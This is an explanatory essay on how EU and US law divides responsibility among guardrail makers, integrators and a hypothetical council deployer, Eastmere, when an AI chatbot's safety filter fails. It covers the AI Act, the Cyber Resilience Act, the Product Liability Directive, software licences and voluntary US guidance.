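If a harmful reply reaches a resident of Eastmere because a filter was off, several parties could have prevented it. The filter's maker chose the default and wrote the instructions. The integrator could have tested the finished chatbot, and the council could have asked to see the test results before launch. How the law divides responsibility among them depends on the country, what the chatbot does and whether the tool is free software.

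### The AI Act and high-risk systems

Three European Union laws bear on the question. Suppose Eastmere is in Ireland, where they would apply. The first, the AI Act, distinguishes the provider of an AI system, who develops it or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. If a contractor sold Eastmere a finished chatbot under its own name, the contractor would be the provider and the council the deployer. If council staff built the chatbot, the council would probably be both.

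The Act's strictest documentation rules cover only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider of such a system must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state how accurate the system is and by which metrics, what could reduce that accuracy, and how to interpret the output. Instructions that gave an outdated default would be incorrect, and leaving a score unexplained would probably make them incomplete. But the provider of the whole chatbot writes these instructions for its deployer. The maker of a guardrail inside the chatbot is normally neither, so the article does not directly govern the guardrail's documentation.

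The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, use them to monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. This works when people notice a fault, but a silent failure may never trigger the duty to stop.

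None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with specified uses in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

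Even then, Eastmere's chatbot would probably not be high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the fields covered, but Lewis Silkin points out that only certain uses in each field count. Assessing who is entitled to a benefit would count, but explaining how to apply probably would not. According to the European Commission, the Act already requires an ordinary chatbot to be designed so that it tells people they are dealing with an AI system.

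### What component suppliers owe the integrator

Suppose a contractor supplied the chatbot and the council later began using it to assess benefit claims. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the council would become the provider of a high-risk system. The contractor would have to cooperate, which now expressly includes telling the council about "known limitations and failure modes". It would not have this duty if it had clearly specified beforehand that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

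The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply. For a guardrail, the agreement could include the default for every setting and notice of any change. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* reproduces a passage of the Act that also mentions components for testing and evaluation, so the maker of an evaluation harness could have the same duty.

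How far this duty extends is unsettled. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that it should bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use in their terms. Otherwise, rules meant for a few risky systems could spread to digital services in general, and some suppliers might withdraw. But if every guardrail maker ruled out high-risk use, integrators would lose the information where it matters most under the Act. (Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes the paper.) Schnurr also recommends that published information always state which versions it covers. Google's 2025 page on Gemini's filters did not meet this standard, because it gave one default for "newer" models without listing them.

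The European Commission's *Article 53* addresses drift directly. It requires makers of general-purpose models to "draw up, keep up-to-date and make available" documentation for integrators, whether or not the finished system is high-risk. This duty would cover the language model behind Eastmere's chatbot. Whether it covers the filters around that model is doubtful, because it concerns the model's capabilities and limitations, and Google Cloud describes its filters as working independently of the model.

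Makers of free and open-source tools have few of these duties. Article 25 exempts them from the written agreement unless they supply a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to publish model cards and data sheets. Article 53 also exempts open models, except those with systemic risk. It is less clear whether an open guard model is exempt. It may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, but the amended Article 25 lists "AI model" separately from "components", and its exemption names only components. The provider of a high-risk chatbot still has to write correct instructions for the whole system, so if it uses an exempt guardrail, it has to find out for itself what the guardrail does.

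### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act has no general rule on default settings, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires hardware and software products to have a "secure by default configuration" where the maker's risk assessment makes this relevant. The maker and a business customer can agree otherwise only if the product is tailor-made.

The maker must also supply clear instructions that allow secure installation and use. A component's instructions must contain what an integrator needs to meet the Act's requirements. Online instructions must stay available for at least ten years, or for as long as the maker supports the product if that is longer, which would help anyone investigating an old fault. Under the Act as adopted, these requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

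The Act is about cybersecurity, and a harassment filter that is off by default is probably not a cybersecurity fault. The Act more plausibly applies to a detector that stops attackers from hijacking a chatbot or prevents personal data leaks, since it requires products to protect the confidentiality of data.

Many safety tools also fall outside its scope. It covers a remote processing service only if the product's maker developed the service, or had it developed, and the product cannot perform one of its functions without that service. A separate moderation service such as OpenAI's therefore seems to be outside its scope. Software that a council develops only for its own use also seems to be outside. It covers free software only if someone supplies the software commercially, which can include charging more for support than the support costs to provide. Organisations that sustain free projects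 intended for commercial use have lighter duties.

### Liability for a defective guardrail

The third law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), concerns compensation for harm. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes. If Eastmere launches its chatbot on 8 December, the 1985 directive will still apply, at least until someone substantially modifies it.

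Under the new directive, software is a product even when it runs in the cloud, and an injured person does not have to prove negligence. Information is not a product, so a false sentence in a guide is not itself a defective product. But a court must consider the instructions for installation and use when deciding whether software is defective. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so DataRobot could not rely solely on having documented that its timeout setting lets unchecked content through.

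If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. A guardrail seems to be such a product. The test is still the safety that the public is entitled to expect, though, and nobody can reasonably expect a detector to catch everything. It would be much easier to call a guardrail defective if it never ran than if it missed a single message.

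The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. A resident harmed after the chatbot answered a message about suicide with the wrong notice might have a claim, if the notice was a cause of the harm. A resident who missed a benefits deadline because of a wrong answer would have no claim. The council could not claim for its own losses, because only natural persons can.

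An injured resident could pursue the maker of the finished chatbot, the maker of a defective component or both. The council might count as the chatbot's maker, since the directive covers both people who develop a product for their own use and publicly funded services. The guardrail's maker could escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the chatbot's design, for example because Eastmere had chosen a threshold of 0.95. This defence would be weaker if the guardrail's quickstart recommended 0.95.

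Software makers also remain liable for defects that their later updates introduce, as long as they still control the software. This matters for a hosted detector that the provider can replace overnight. The directive excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into its product is liable for the defects.

A resident who cannot see the configuration would find it hard to prove any of this. If the resident shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs and old versions of the documentation. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

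### Licences and service terms

The directive prevents makers from using a contract to exclude liability to an injured person, but it does not give Eastmere similar protection if the council wants its own money back. NeMo Guardrails uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides software "WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND" and makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using it. Inspect uses the MIT licence, which provides software "AS IS". Neither licence guarantees that the documentation is accurate.

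Terms for hosted services often contain a similar disclaimer and allow the provider to change the service. Some business contracts also warrant that the service will work substantially as documented, in which case a guide that still gives an old default may be evidence of a breach. Customers without that warranty may have no remedy. Promises of notice can also leave out changes that matter to customers. OpenAI's six months' notice covers the retirement of models, but an integrator using `omni-moderation-latest` also needs to know when that name is assigned to a new model.

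### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, address catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither sets a general standard for a guardrail's instructions or defaults. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so it could cover a false claim about a filter against biological weapons but would not cover an outdated page about harassment thresholds.

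Federal guidance addresses the subject more directly but is voluntary. The Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that software makers choose secure defaults and "document each setting for software administrators". Suggested details include a setting's purpose, options, default value and security relevance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations monitor the third-party components they use, which puts part of the work on integrators.

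The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) goes further on defaults in its Secure by Design guidance. Many manufacturers publish a "hardening guide" that tells customers how to make a product safer. CISA wants them to ship products with the safe settings already on, along with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each one. For Gemini, that would mean having filters on by default and a page explaining what protection developers lose by turning them off.

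### Which failures the European rules would reach

| Failure | AI Act, if the chatbot is high-risk | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini filters off by default | Supplier agreement could require notice | Probably not | Only if covered damage follows |
| Hosted detector replaced without notice | Supplier agreement could require notice | Probably not | Later updates count, if covered damage follows |
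| NeMo Guardrails allowing structured results | Maker exempt as open source | Only if supplied commercially and a security risk | A business that builds it in is liable; NVIDIA only if its supply was commercial |
| Drupal replies passing unchecked | Maker exempt as open source | At most, lighter duties unless supplied commercially | A leaked email address alone is not covered |
| Misleading published benchmark score | Not directly | No | Information is not a product |

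The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, since no court appears to have applied these rules to a guardrail. In every row, the party responsible for the finished chatbot is more accountable than the maker of a free component.

### Whether makers or integrators should bear the duty

The case for making toolmakers responsible is that they know things about their tools that integrators don't. Only Google knows when it will change a Gemini default, and an integrator cannot inspect a detector that runs on OpenAI's servers. Giving makers this duty also saves time. If 1,000 teams each spend two hours discovering a changed default, they spend 2,000 hours learning what the maker could have announced in one hour.

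Integrators also know things that the maker does not. Schnurr notes that suppliers may know about coming changes, while integrators know the application and how its parts interact. NVIDIA cannot tell which threshold suits Eastmere's residents or whether the council's code acts on a block decision. Accurate instructions also do not guarantee correct use, as Google's often-ignored rule for sentiment scores showed. Volunteers who give software away may stop if doing so brings legal duties.

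These arguments concern different facts, so both can be accepted. Makers who sell a tool should answer for its defaults, what its scores mean, how it behaves when a check fails, and any change to these. Integrators should answer for the thresholds they set and for testing the assembled application. The deploying organisation should make sure that somebody ran those tests and still watches the results. When the tool is free, the business or public body that builds it into a service is better placed than an unpaid author to pay for checking it.

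The law leaves much of this to contracts, and a public buyer has some power over their terms. The Cyber Resilience Act expressly allows any organisation to set stricter requirements for the products it buys. Eastmere could require a dated detector version, written notice before any safety default changes, and a warranty that the service matches its documentation. A small council may not be able to negotiate such terms with Google or OpenAI, but it could ask the contractor that builds its chatbot for them.
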